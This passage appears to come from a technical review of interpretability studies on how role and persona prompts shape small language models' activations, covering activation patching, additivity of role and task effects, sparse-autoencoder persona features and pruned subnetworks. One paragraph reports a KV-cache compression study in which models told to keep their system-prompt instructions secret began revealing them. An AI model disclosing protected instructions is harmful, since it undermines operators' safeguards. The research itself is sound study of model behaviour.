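
In another experiment, the researchers ran the model as an "Asian student" but replaced the output of an MLP layer with its output from the "good student" run. When they did this in the first layer, the heads that favoured racial identities attended much less to the role word, even when they replaced the output only at that word. Replacing the output of later layers made little difference for most heads. This is the best evidence in the study that the middle attention heads use the output of the first MLP layer.

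However, the heads might respond to the word "Asian" anywhere, including in a question about Asian history. Poonia and Jain suggest that developers could reduce bias by modifying or disabling components like these. Developers would first need to check whether the same heads help the model answer ordinary questions about Asia.

Poonia and Jain also patched in only one direction, from the run with the correct answer into the run with the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that this shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching in the opposite direction shows which ones are necessary. The results can differ when two heads supply the same information. Restoring either one brings back the correct answer, but corrupting only one doesn't change the answer because the other still works. The heads that Poonia and Jain found can therefore carry the role word's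 influence, but corrupting any one of them might not remove it.

### The patched questions are probably close calls

The patched questions make up only 0.5 to 2.1 percent of the benchmark, depending on the pair. Most of them were probably near-ties, since a single adjective changed the result.

Research on other small changes supports this. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models French questions with missing apostrophes, missing accents or typing errors. They sorted the questions that each model had answered correctly without the edits into four groups, by the gap in probability between its top two answers. In all six models, including Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the edits produced the most wrong answers in the group with the smallest gaps.

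The near balance between gains and losses fits this explanation too. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found the same balance after compressing models, including the much larger Llama 2 70B. It attributes the balance to two effects that roughly cancel out. A wrong answer can change to another wrong answer, which limits the gains, but models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so these change more often.

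The patching effects were also small. The colour scale in Poonia and Jain's plots of the layer results runs only from −0.2 to 0.2. Raising one option's logit by 0.2 relative to another's shifts an even choice between them to 55 percent against 45. A shift of that size can change which option the model prefers when the two are nearly tied, but rarely otherwise.

So the patching results come from a small and unusual set of questions. The adjective might affect the other 98 percent or so through the same layers, but the study does not test this. It could have measured changes in logits on all questions, including those where the answer stayed the same.

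Choosing the questions this way also guarantees part of the result. The first role always led to the correct answer and the second never did, so copying all the activations from the first run into the second would restore the correct answer every time. A positive average effect is therefore not evidence that either role is better, and only the location of the effect is informative.

This undermines one of the study's claims about bias. Patching from "helpful assistant" into "Asian student" or "White student" had larger effects than patching between most other pairs, and it moved the model towards the correct answer. Poonia and Jain take this as a sign that the patched components introduce bias when the model has a specific identity. But they patched only on questions that the helpful assistant got right and the student got wrong. The Asian student got 227 questions right that the helpful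 assistant got wrong, and patching from the student into the assistant on those questions would make the assistant look like the biased role. A simpler explanation for the larger effect may be that these pairs also replace "assistant" with "student".

### An early effect is partly expected

The first MLP layer is among the first components to process the swapped word, so a strong effect there is not very surprising, whatever the word means. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP layer in GPT-2 strongly influences the output regardless of the task.

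Patching the MLP layer leaves the original word's vector in the residual stream, where later heads could still read it. The patch works anyway, which suggests that later heads rely heavily on the first layer's processed version of the word. The location of the important attention layers is also informative, because the architecture does not require attention to carry the word's influence to the last token in layers 9 to 11.

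The same general route appears in tasks without a role. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found that when a model recalls a fact, such as the city a landmark is in, early MLP layers add information about the subject of the sentence, and attention layers then extract the requested fact. A model may process "good" in "You are a good student" much as it processes "Colosseum" in "The Colosseum is in".

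### No comparison with an unrelated word

Neither the paper nor its appendices include a control that swaps a word unrelated to identity. All 16 adjectives describe the student and appear in the same place in the prompt. A simple control would be to replace "choose" with "select" in the instructions, find the questions whose answers change, and apply the same patching to those questions.

Changing one word of the role would probably change some of the model's answers. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) cites earlier research in which replacing "have" with "include" in a question affected models' performance. Irrelevant details in a role can improve accuracy. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that on 3 to 14 percent of tasks, depending on the model, every persona in a group such as names or favourite colours gave significantly higher accuracy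 than no persona.

The closest available substitute for the missing control uses meaningless text. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 1,000 tokens of random letters, such as "qzdk cfkywa", before 500 MMLU questions and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. In an intermediate training version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the average probability fell by 2.1 percentage points, but the average size of the change on a single question was 6.9 points. In Gemma 4 12B, slightly above the small range, the figures were 0.1 and 8.4. Nonsense can therefore raise the probability on some questions and lower it on others, as a role word can, although adding 1,000 tokens is a much larger change than replacing one adjective.

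Zhang and colleagues also compared the nonsense with random tokens, web pages and unrelated questions. In OLMo 3 7B Instruct, these four kinds of irrelevant text tended to affect the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.70 between their effects. A similar comparison would be useful for roles. If "bad student" mostly changed the same answers as a line of random letters, the effect would depend more on which answers are easily changed than on the idea of a bad student.

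The comparison would also miss any general machinery the model has for adopting a role. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching finds components that respond to the difference between two prompts and misses those that treat both prompts alike. "You are a good student" and "You are a bad student" both assign a role, so such machinery would work in much the same way in both runs.

Poonia and Jain have found a plausible causal route by which one word influences answers to close multiple-choice questions. It runs from the first MLP layer through the middle attention layers to the answer. They have not shown that this route is specific to roles. If the control with "choose" and "select" identified the same layers and heads, the route would transmit the effects of words in general. If the layers were the same but the heads differed, the heads from the original experiment would be better candidates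 for something specific to identity.

The measurements also stop at the first token of the answer. *As X, Do Y* (2026) found that a model can keep attending back to the role text in longer answers.

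## How a role and a task combine in models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters

Poonia and Jain changed the role but kept the same kind of task, a multiple-choice question. In ordinary use the task varies too, so a user may tell a model to act as a chef and write a haiku. *As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026) studied such combinations of role and task in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Qwen-2.5-3B. If a role changes the activations in the same way whatever the task, the combined effect of a role and a task should equal the sum of their separate effects. Xu found that this was roughly true near the start of the answer, but that a vector built from the sum could not replace the role text.

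### Four prompts and an interaction term

The method compares four prompts. The baseline role is "a thoughtful person", and the baseline task is to give advice to someone facing a difficult decision. If the role is Yoda and the task is a haiku about Monday mornings, the prompts are:

- Baseline (BB): a thoughtful person gives advice.
- Role only (XB): Yoda gives advice.
- Task only (BY): a thoughtful person writes the haiku.
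- Both (XY): Yoda writes the haiku.

Let h be the activation at a given layer and token. Then:

role effect: Δ_X = h_XB − h_BB

task effect: Δ_Y = h_BY − h_BB

interaction = h_XY − (h_BB + Δ_X + Δ_Y)

The interaction is the part of the change in activation that the sum of the role's effect and the task's effect doesn't explain. If it is zero, the Yoda role changes the activation by the same amount and in the same direction whether the task is to give advice or write a haiku.

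Suppose the activations have only two numbers, with h_BB = (4, 2), h_XB = (5, 2), h_BY = (5, 5) and h_XY = (6, 6). The role effect is (1, 0) and the task effect is (1, 3). Adding both to the baseline h_BB gives a predicted (6, 5). The interaction is h_XY minus this prediction, which is (0, 1).

The cosine between the predicted activation, (6, 5), and the actual one, (6, 6), is 0.996, even though the interaction is as long as the role effect. The role changes the activation by (1, 1) during the haiku, from (5, 5) to (6, 6), but by (1, 0) during the advice. The cosine between those two changes is only 0.71. To find out whether a role has the same effect in every task, a researcher therefore has to compare the interaction with the role effect, because almost any prediction looks good when the interaction is compared with the whole activation.

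The baseline prompt also assigns a role, though a bland one, so any computation the model uses for every role cancels out, as in Poonia and Jain's comparisons. The role effect here is the difference between telling the model to be Yoda and telling it to be a thoughtful person.

### The sum works in early and middle layers

Xu tested the sum by running the model on the full prompt, with both role and task, and replacing its activations at one layer with h_BB + Δ_X + Δ_Y. The replacement covered the last prompt token and the first two answer tokens, where the model moves from processing input to generating output.

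To measure how much the replacement changed the model's predictions, Xu first generated ten tokens with the unmodified model. Xu then ran the model on the same ten tokens with the replacement in place and calculated the KL divergence between the two sets of token probabilities.

The first set of prompts combined four famous people (Warren Buffett, Karl Marx, Yoda and Maya Angelou) with three tasks, making 12 combinations, or cells. The table gives the median results for Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. The last column converts each KL into the shift from an even yes-or-no choice that would produce the same KL.

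| Layer | Approximate depth | Median KL (nats) | Equivalent shift from 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23% | 0.0004 | 51–49 |
| 10 | 38% | 0.033 | 63–37 |
| 14 | 54% | 0.371 | 90–10 |
| 18 | 69% | 1.371 | none (the maximum is 0.69) |

The sum of the separate role and task effects is a nearly perfect substitute for their combined effect at layer 6, but a poor one at layer 18. At the early and middle layers, the two effects point in partly independent directions.

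A second set combined eight longer roles with six tasks, making 48 pairs. One role was a primary-care physician with 25 years of practice who listens carefully and explains options clearly, and another was a chef trained in classical French technique. The tasks included reviewing a software design and commenting on universal basic income. Xu ran this set only on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and again found that the sum kept the output close to normal. The paper's text gives the same medians for Qwen-2.5-1.5B on both sets, which may be a reporting error, so the Gemma results are the safer evidence.

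Xu also reports large errors in particular cells and in late layers that the medians do not show, but does not identify which combinations of role and task cause them. Every prompt was a single cooperative request in English.

### Small effects tend to add

Some additivity would appear even if the model had no special way of separating roles from tasks. Suppose a role multiplies some quantity by 1 + a and a task multiplies it by 1 + b. Together they give

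(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab

The interaction is ab. When a and b are both 0.1, it is 0.01, a tenth of either effect, but when both are 1, it is as large as either effect. The same holds for any smooth function, so the effects of two small changes almost always add up approximately.

The size of the effects therefore matters, and it differs between Xu's models. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, compared the activations of 17 models on the same questions with and without a system prompt. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the pattern of relationships among activations matches between the two conditions and equals 1 when the pattern is the same. They counted a layer as changed if its average CKA fell below 0.95.

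By this standard, system prompts changed 12 of the 26 layers in Gemma-2-2B, 5 of 36 in Qwen-2.5-3B and only 1 of 28 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Role prompts had larger effects than most other kinds, but they still changed only about 8 percent of the layers in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. CKA is insensitive to small changes, so the other layers may also have changed slightly. Still, additivity is less impressive in Qwen-2.5-1.5B than in Gemma because the prompts changed Qwen-2.5-1.5B less.

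### A low KL may mean that the site hardly matters

Xu concludes that the sum is causally sufficient in the early and middle layers, meaning that it can replace the real activation without changing the output. But the intervention left the role text in the prompt, so attention heads in every later layer could still get information about the role from "Yoda". If the model makes little use of the last token's activation at layer 6, many other vectors would also produce a low KL there.

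Earlier work suggests this is a serious possibility. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) gave models a short story followed by a question about it. They then replaced the activation at the last token with one from a prompt that had a different story and often a different question. In Pythia-2.8b, replacing it before layer 13 did not change the answer. When they replaced it at layer 15 or 16, the model answered the other prompt's question about the original story. After layer 27, it mostly gave the other prompt's answer.

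In the models that could do this task, the middle stage, in which the replacement transferred the question, was at roughly 40 to 80 percent of the model's depth. Xu's best results come from Gemma's layers 6 and 10, which are at 23 and 38 percent. If Gemma works in a similar way, even an activation from the wrong prompt might do little harm at those layers.

*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (Pola and Balasubramanian, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts came in pairs that differed in one instruction word, such as whether to return the value listed for "fruit" or for "metal". In the early layers, the instruction's influence was still at the instruction word. Swapping the activation there often changed the answer, while swapping it at the last token almost never did. In later layers, swapping at the instruction word stopped changing the answer, and swapping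 at the last token began to change it.

These studies used short factual answers, and Xu replaced activations at three tokens instead of one, so the layers may not correspond exactly. A direct control would insert the task-only activation, h_BY, at the same tokens and layer. Xu does not report a KL for this replacement, so the sum's KL of 0.033 at layer 10 does not show how much of the error from leaving out the role the sum removes. If the task-only KL were 0.05, the sum would remove only a third of that error, and if it were 1.0, the sum would remove 97 percent.

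The rise in KL with depth is ambiguous for the same reason. The role and task may interact more in later layers, or the same relative error may raise KL more once the model depends on these tokens. Measuring the interaction at each layer as a share of the role effect would help separate these explanations.

### What happened to role-typical words

Xu also checked whether the model's answers still sounded like the role. Before the experiment, Xu chose marker words for each of the eight longer roles, based on the roles' descriptions. The engineer's words included "scalability" and "fault tolerance", and the chef's included "seasonal" and "mise en place". The test covered 24 cells, and the percentages correspond to small numbers of answers.

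| Condition | Answers with role-typical words |
|---|---|
| Normal run with the full prompt | 16 of 24 (66.7%) |
| Activation replaced with the sum | 14 of 24 (58.3%) |
| Role effect subtracted from the activation | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| Role text absent | 1 of 24 (4.2%) |

Most answers in the first two rows kept their role-typical words, but answers kept them just as well when Xu subtracted the role effect. The first two rows are therefore weak evidence for the additive account. With so few answers, the differences among the first three rows mean little.

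The subtraction comes close to the missing control. Taking the role effect away from the full activation leaves

h_XY − Δ_X = h_BY + interaction

In the two-number example, subtracting (1, 0) from (6, 6) gives (5, 6), which is the task-only activation (5, 5) plus the interaction (0, 1). If the interaction is as small as the additive account requires, the subtraction leaves almost nothing of the role in the activation at the start of the answer. The model still used the role's vocabulary. The interaction could have carried the role, but then the role and task effects would not simply add up.

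The role-typical words nearly vanished without the role text, but they did not depend on the role effect at these tokens.

The markers are a rough measure. A third of the normal answers contained none, so the test could not detect a loss in those cases. The teacher's list included common phrases such as "for example", although the low count without the role text suggests that accidental matches were rare. Several markers also appear in the role descriptions, so a model can copy a word such as "seasonal" from the chef's description without adopting the role in any broader sense.

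### Replacing the role text with a vector

Xu tested whether the activation at the start of the answer contains all the role information the model uses, by removing the role text from the prompt and inserting a stored activation. If it did, a developer could replace a long role description with a single vector, calculated once and stored.

Without the role text, the median KL divergence from the normal output was 3.05 nats. Inserting the sum of the baseline, role effect and task effect lowered it by 7 percent, to 2.84. Inserting the true activation, h_XY, instead lowered it by 13 percent, to 2.64.

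The second result is more informative. The true activation includes the interaction, so errors in the sum cannot explain why it failed to bring the output close to normal. Replacing activations at many layers also failed to do this. The output depended on something that was not in these activations.

In the marker test, subtracting the role effect at the start of the answer barely reduced the role-typical words. Activation patching in the opposite direction, which inserted the full activation into a prompt without the role, barely restored the output. The two tests used different measures, but both indicate that most of the role's influence reaches the answer by another route.

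Xu's explanation is that the model keeps attending to the role text as it writes. If a model in the role of a chef is halfway through a paragraph about Monday's menu, an attention query about what to cook may match "seasonal ingredients" in the role text, and one about how to explain a step may match the part about teaching young cooks. Removing the role text also removes its keys and values. The inserted vector may still influence the next few words, but apart from that vector, later tokens can draw on the role only through what the model has already written.

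### Why one vector falls short of a long prompt

The difficulty arises partly because an attention head weights the stored values differently for each query. Suppose, leaving aside the rest of the prompt, that the role text has two tokens with values (1, 0) and (0, 1). One query might split its attention 80–20 and receive (0.8, 0.2), while a later query might split it 20–80 and receive (0.2, 0.8). If a single token replaced the pair, both queries would receive the same vector.

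Zhu and Zhu (2026) proved a more general result in *One Token Can Be Enough*. Under certain conditions, changing the activation of one existing token, with all other activations held fixed, can exactly reproduce the effect of an added prompt token on one attention head. If the query changes, the match stays exact only if the relevant comparisons with the keys are unaffected. Each additional prompt token can add another comparison and so reduce the range of queries for which the match is exact. In OLMo 3 7B, the error tended to grow with prompt length, which may limit how well the result applies to Xu's longer roles, since they have dozens of tokens.

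*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes a related limit. Changing a model's weights can exactly reproduce the effect of part of a prompt, but the required change is different for every token the model processes. The best single change, by squared error, is the average of those changes. How well it approximates the prompt's effect depends on how much that effect varies from token to token.

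### Which tokens hold the role

Xu's experiment does not show that the model attends directly to the role words when it answers. Deleting those words also changes what the model computes at every later token in the prompt, because the attention heads at those tokens can no longer use the role. When the model processes "You are Yoda. Write a haiku.", it may store information about Yoda at "haiku" or at the final full stop. The model could then use that information to answer without attending to the word "Yoda".

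Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, found strong evidence of such storage for a different kind of information. A typical prompt allowed the model to cancel an order only if its status was "pending", then gave the status. After the model had read everything, Li replaced the stored keys and values at the status with those for a new status, but the model still decided according to the old one. Replacing the keys and values at all later tokens changed the decision completely.

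In three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, transferring the eight most influential later tokens recovered 74 to 79 percent of the change in the decision, while transferring eight random tokens recovered at most 3.5 percent. The influential tokens were often punctuation marks and line breaks. The models apparently computed the decision while processing the prompt and stored it at these tokens.

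A role could work in the same way, but a model is more likely to refer back to the original words when it writes a long answer. Li found that when an 8-billion-parameter model reasoned step by step before deciding, changing only the status changed the decision. The model evidently used the status again while writing.

Experiments on compressing the KV cache also suggest that models rely on the original words of an instruction. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B with system prompts that told the model to keep its instructions secret and then gave it another instruction. Several compression methods removed more of the stored keys and values for the secrecy instruction than for the other one. The models then increasingly revealed their instructions while still following the other instruction fairly well. Later tokens could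 use the secrecy instruction before the deletion, so what they stored about it was not always enough to keep the model following it. But the compression also removed some of the later tokens' entries, so this evidence is less direct.

A cleaner test for roles would be to let the model read the full prompt and then delete only the keys and values at the role words. If a model given the chef role still mentioned seasonal ingredients, later tokens would be carrying the role information. If it stopped mentioning them, it would have been relying on the role words directly.

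### When a single position is enough

One token can sometimes shape a whole answer, despite Xu's failure to replace the role text. Zhu and Zhu added a vector to the activation at only the last prompt token. They tested Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B on refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness and two answer formats. Adding the vector at that one token often achieved much of the effect of adding it at every generated token. It could also influence the format of a final answer that came after reasoning.

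Those behaviours are simpler than a detailed role. Once a model has begun its answer with "Sorry", it can continue the refusal by attending to its own words. A first sentence about a menu does much less to determine what a French-trained chef would say about a software design. Zhu and Zhu also chose the strength of their vectors to balance control and accuracy, while Xu inserted activations at their natural size. Zhu and Zhu do not know whether the effect persists through a lasting internal state or through the words the model has already written.

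Where the vector is inserted may also matter. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) took the activation at the final punctuation mark of an instruction, such as one asking whether an animal can fly. They then removed the instruction and inserted the activation at a filler token. In OLMo-2 1B and 7B, this partly restored the right answer. The filler came before the question, so every token of the question could attend to it, whereas Xu inserted the activation after the model had read the prompt.

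Inserting the activations from two layers at once improved the answer's rank by more than the sum of the two separate improvements. This interaction is between layers, whereas Xu's is between a role and a task, but it shows that testing layers one at a time can underestimate their combined effect. Xu's attempt with many layers partly addresses this problem, although it did not place the vectors where the rest of the prompt could use them.

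The complexity of the task also seems to matter. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) inserted single vectors representing a task the model had learned from examples in the prompt. In Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this worked well for 12 of 14 simple tasks, such as finding antonyms. For the other two, which involved counting, the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave. The vectors could support longer answers, but their influence faded when the answer had several independent parts.

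A probe could identify the task from tokens throughout the prompt, but vectors from most of those tokens could not make a model perform the task. Xu's role effect may be similar. It is present at the start of the answer, and one can calculate it by subtraction, but it does not contain enough to produce the role's behaviour.

### What this means for a compact role state

Xu's results are evidence against the specific idea that a small model condenses a role description into a single vector at the start of the answer and works from that vector afterwards. In Gemma-2-2B, a 30-token role leaves keys and values at 30 positions in each of 26 layers, and the tokens after it can store further information. The model can combine this stored information differently for each word it generates.

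The model could still have a compact role state if it rebuilds much the same role direction at each new token by attending to the prompt again. The direction would be compact at any one moment, even though its source was spread over the prompt. Inserting a vector once would then fail, but adding it at every token might work, as in steering with averaged role vectors.

Additivity would be useful evidence for such a direction if the interaction proved small compared with the role effect. "Chef" would then move the activations in much the same way for a haiku as for a design review, which is one requirement of a stable role. But this wouldn't show that the direction is specific to roles, because Xu combined only roles with tasks. A sentence about the weather or a request to answer in French might combine with the task just as additively.

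## Searching for separate features and subnetworks for each persona

A role could have its own internal structure even though Xu could not replace the role text with a single vector. When told "You are a chef", a model might use hundreds of features, or millions of weights, that matter little when it plays a lawyer. Researchers have looked for such structure using sparse autoencoders and by deleting weights, and some report a largely separate circuit or subnetwork for each persona. Their results are the strongest case for role pathways in small models.

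### How features and attribution graphs work

A single number in an activation usually helps to represent many unrelated things, so researchers look for more meaningful units. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation x as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_m d_m

Here b is a constant vector, each direction d_i is a feature, and f_i, which is never negative, is how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many features at once, so most strengths are zero on any one token.

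The autoencoder's dictionary has more directions than the activation has numbers. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can then represent the activation (1.2, 1.6) using only the third direction, at strength 2. Without that direction, it would need both of the others.

Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts where it is most active or the words its direction makes more likely, so a name such as "cooking" is an interpretation. An autoencoder can also split one concept across several features that are active on different texts.

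An attribution graph shows how features affect one another on a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens. Each edge estimates how much one node directly contributes to another. If feature A is active at strength 2 and each unit adds 0.5 to feature B, the edge from A to B has a weight of 1. Researchers then remove the weak nodes and edges to get a proposed circuit. The usual method holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph does not explain why a head attended to the role text.

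Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gives a preliminary example from Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model of undisclosed size. With the prompt "You are a preschool student", the model said it did not know the square root of 27 and suggested playing with blocks. When prompted as a graduate student, it answered correctly. In the graph for the first prompt, features for preschool students led to features for young children and for role-playing as a child, which strengthened a path to "I don't know". A feature for hard problems also affected this path, and it was active for the graduate student too. Amplifying just one of the child-related features made the model say it was five years old.

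### Eight personas in Gemma-2-2B

In *Persona Subgraphs*, Murugan (2025) used these tools to compare eight personas in Gemma-2-2B. On average, personas shared only 21.3 percent of their features (range 15.9 to 27.1 percent). Each persona also had 620 to 1,369 signature features, concentrated in layers 21 to 24 of the model's 26. As a causal check, Murugan amplified these features and found that this reliably transformed the output. Murugan concludes that personas are high-level programs built on top of shared language processing.

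The percentages are Jaccard indices, which divide the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. If two personas have 1,000 features each and share s of them, the index is s / (2,000 − s). An index of 0.213 means they share about 351 features, or roughly 35 percent of each persona's set.

The index also falls when the sets differ in size. If one persona has 1,000 features and another has those same 1,000 plus 1,000 more, the index is only 0.5.

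### What would count as a low overlap

Chance is a poor standard for judging 0.213. With a dictionary of 16,384 features in each of 26 layers, two random sets of 1,000 features would share about two. The personas share far more than that, but any two English prompts probably would too.

A perfect index of 1 is a poor standard too, because two measurements of the same persona would probably not reach it. Suppose a persona always uses the same features, but each measurement detects any one of them with probability p. Both measurements detect a share p² of the features, and at least one detects 2p − p². The expected index is then approximately

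p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

If p is 0.8, the index is 0.67. If p is 0.35, it is 0.21, about the same as Murugan's average, even though the persona's features never changed. A feature can go undetected because it falls just below the autoencoder's threshold, or because the researcher removes it from the graph as too weak.

The most useful baseline is the overlap between two paraphrases of one persona, such as "You are a chef" and "Act as a professional cook". If the paraphrases had an index of 0.25, two sets of 1,000 features would share 400, and changing the persona would lower that by only about 49, to 351. If they had an index of 0.7, the sets would share about 824, and most of the drop to 351 would come from the change of persona. Murugan's abstract mentions no such baseline.

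The steering check also needs a control with random directions. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) added 50 random directions at each of three layers in Gemma-3-4B. Depending on the layer, 40 to 72 percent of them passed the study's test for a consistent effect on the text. Most of these effects differed between kinds of prompt or were hard to describe, so steering results are more convincing when the steered text clearly fits the persona. Murugan's abstract does not mention a control with random features.

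### Features for a role or for its subject

A model writes about sauces as a chef and about contracts as a lawyer. Different subject features would be active for the two personas even if the model processed every role in the same way. The features for sauces would also be active if the model answered a question about sauces without a role.

Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering*, looked for role-play features in Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B. For arithmetic, the model played a mathematics teacher, and for commonsense questions it played a quiz contestant. The researchers ran 1,000 questions from each benchmark with and without the role prompt, using five wordings per role. They then scored each feature:

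score = increase in average strength + β × increase in how often the feature is active

The number β sets the weight of the second part. The researchers added a weighted sum of the 15 highest-scoring features at the last token of a prompt without a role. This raised accuracy in 25 of 27 combinations of model, benchmark and number of worked examples. The role prompts raised it in only 12, even with the best of the five wordings each time.

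The features seem to represent the subject at least as much as the role. The top feature for arithmetic promoted words such as "math", and the top feature for commonsense questions promoted "quiz" and "trivia". The role prompts contained "mathematics" and "quiz". Some steered answers began with "Math is a process." Since each subject had only one role, the role and the subject always changed together. A plain sentence such as "This is a mathematics problem" might have activated the same features, but the study did not test one.

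Steering also did not reproduce the role prompts' effects. The table shows accuracy without worked examples on CommonsenseQA and SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems.

| Model and benchmark | No role | Best role prompt | Steering with 15 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, SVAMP | 31.6% | 55.1% | 34.2% |
| Gemma2-9B, SVAMP | 37.5% | 75.3% | 45.1% |
| Llama3.1-8B, SVAMP | 59.8% | 54.6% | 63.7% |
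| Gemma2-2B, CommonsenseQA | 17.2% | 25.9% | 20.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, CommonsenseQA | 41.7% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| Llama3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 31.9% | 27.3% | 39.8% |

In Gemma2-9B on SVAMP, the features produced only about a fifth of the role prompt's gain. In 14 of the 27 combinations, the role prompt lowered accuracy, but steering with features taken from that prompt raised accuracy. So these features can improve answers, but they do not explain the role prompt's effect.

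Some of the gains may also come from clearer answers instead of better reasoning. Without a role, Gemma2-2B scored 17.2 percent on CommonsenseQA, below the 20 percent expected from guessing among the five options. The researchers limited answers to 150 tokens and note that models did not consistently follow a fixed answer format without worked examples.

Features that researchers had linked to reasoning had a similar problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analysed 40 such features in Gemma-2-2B, choosing ones that individual words did not seem to explain, and found that none was a genuine reasoning feature. It classified 36 of them, with high confidence, as responding to confounds such as discourse markers, formal sentence structure and subject vocabulary.

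For personas, comparing features on the same fixed text under each role would reduce this problem.

### Persona statements in late layers

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-8B, Granite-7B and Mistral-7B fixed statements without role prompts. Each statement either fit or did not fit one of 14 personas, which covered political views, ethical theories and personality traits. For example, one statement for the extravert persona was "Lively, adventurous, willing to take risks".

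The researchers compared activations at the last token of each statement. In all three models, the large differences between matching and non-matching statements were in the last third of the 32 layers. For agreeableness in Llama3-8B, the distance between the centres of the two groups rose from 0.4 in layer 1 to 27.6 in the last layer. Much of this increase may come from the residual stream vectors growing longer as layers add to them. The silhouette score, which measures separation on a scale from −1 to 1 and does not depend on length, rose less, from 0.50 to 0.79.

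Cintas and colleagues then searched the last layer of Llama3-8B for the activation entries that best identified each persona. The five ethical theories shared 719 of the 4,096 entries, and each had only 15 to 57 of its own. The four political personas were more distinct, with 386 shared entries and 84 to 227 unique to each.

The topic was easier to detect than the persona. When the method picked out statements about politics, ethics or personality, 89 to nearly 100 percent of its selections were correct. It reliably separated only four of the 14 personas from others on the same topic. For nine of the other ten, at most 63 percent of the selected statements belonged to the right persona.

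These results show how a model represents text that expresses a view, but a model can represent a conservative statement without adopting a conservative role.

Differences in upcoming words should also be clearest in the late layers, because those are closest to the output. A chef and a lawyer need different words, even if the model chooses them by the same process. This could explain why Murugan's features are concentrated in layers 21 to 24.

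### A shared core in Gemma and Llama

Danilov and colleagues controlled for subject matter better. They compared Gemma-3-4B as its default Assistant with four personas: Jamy, a janitor in a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; an assembly robot; and Poppy, a dog. In a third setting, the model wrote stories about other characters. The users' messages expressed emotions, and two thirds of the messages were identical for the Assistant and every persona. They took features only from the tokens between the user's message and the answer, and from the words "you" and "I".

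They removed rare features and features that were about equally common in every setting. For the tokens between turns, they also removed features that disappeared when they changed "You are" to "You're" or "Respond as". They then steered with each remaining feature and kept those with a consistent effect on the text.

Only 196 of the 26,364 features active at layer 22 remained after the filtering steps. The study does not report how many features each step removed, so the drop does not show how many were sensitive to wording. The rewording was also mild, since it left the persona description unchanged.

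| Layer (of 34) | Features kept | Shared by all four personas | Also shared with the Assistant | Present in any one persona or the Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 108 | 34 | 24 | 53–58% |
| 17 | 225 | 30 | 20 | 35–46% |
| 22 | 196 | 12 | 9 | 26–35% |

The researchers counted a feature as present in a persona if its average activation there was at least half its highest average across the personas and the Assistant.

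The personas kept several features of the Assistant. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5 percent of samples for every persona. Features like this were almost absent when the model wrote stories. Danilov and colleagues conclude that the personas build on the Assistant instead of replacing it.

The personas differed mostly in tone and subject. Poppy had features for "dog" and "childlike", and Jane had features for "teacher" and "friendly". Most of these features could also affect the ordinary Assistant. When the researchers steered it with the subject features at layer 22, 71 percent had a consistent effect. A "teacher" feature can therefore bring teaching into an answer even when the prompt doesn't assign a teacher role.

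The study also found features for playing a character in general. One at layer 9 was active in 4 percent of samples from the Assistant, 45 percent from Jane and at least 97 percent from each of the other three personas. It was also active in every story. Amplifying it made characters more vivid, and suppressing it brought back the Assistant's usual manner. In Llama-3.1-8B, a similar feature was never active for the Assistant in single-turn conversations but was active in nearly every sample for each persona.

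Danilov and colleagues could find a general mechanism like this because, unlike Poonia and Jain, they also compared the roles with no role. Their finding is good evidence that a role prompt can change a small model's general way of responding. Since the same mechanism works for a dog, a robot and a fictional character, the finding is also evidence that the model has a general mechanism for role-playing rather than a separate one for each role.

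The main results held in Llama-3.1-8B, where the number of features shared by all four personas fell from 57 in an early layer to 22 in a late one. The results from both models are consistent with the personas starting from much the same features and diverging in later layers. However, four personas this different are easier to separate than a doctor and a nurse would be.

### Carving a persona out of the weights

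Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, looked for personas in the weights of Llama-3-8B and two larger models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen2.5-14B. Their method is a form of pruning, which deletes part of a model, and it needs no further training:

1. Run the model on a small set of texts for one persona. For each weight matrix, record the average absolute size of every input.

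2. Multiply the absolute value of each weight by the average size of its input. The result is the weight's importance score.

3. For each output of the matrix, keep a fixed share of the weights with the highest scores and set the others to zero. The resulting pattern of ones and zeros is the persona's binary mask.

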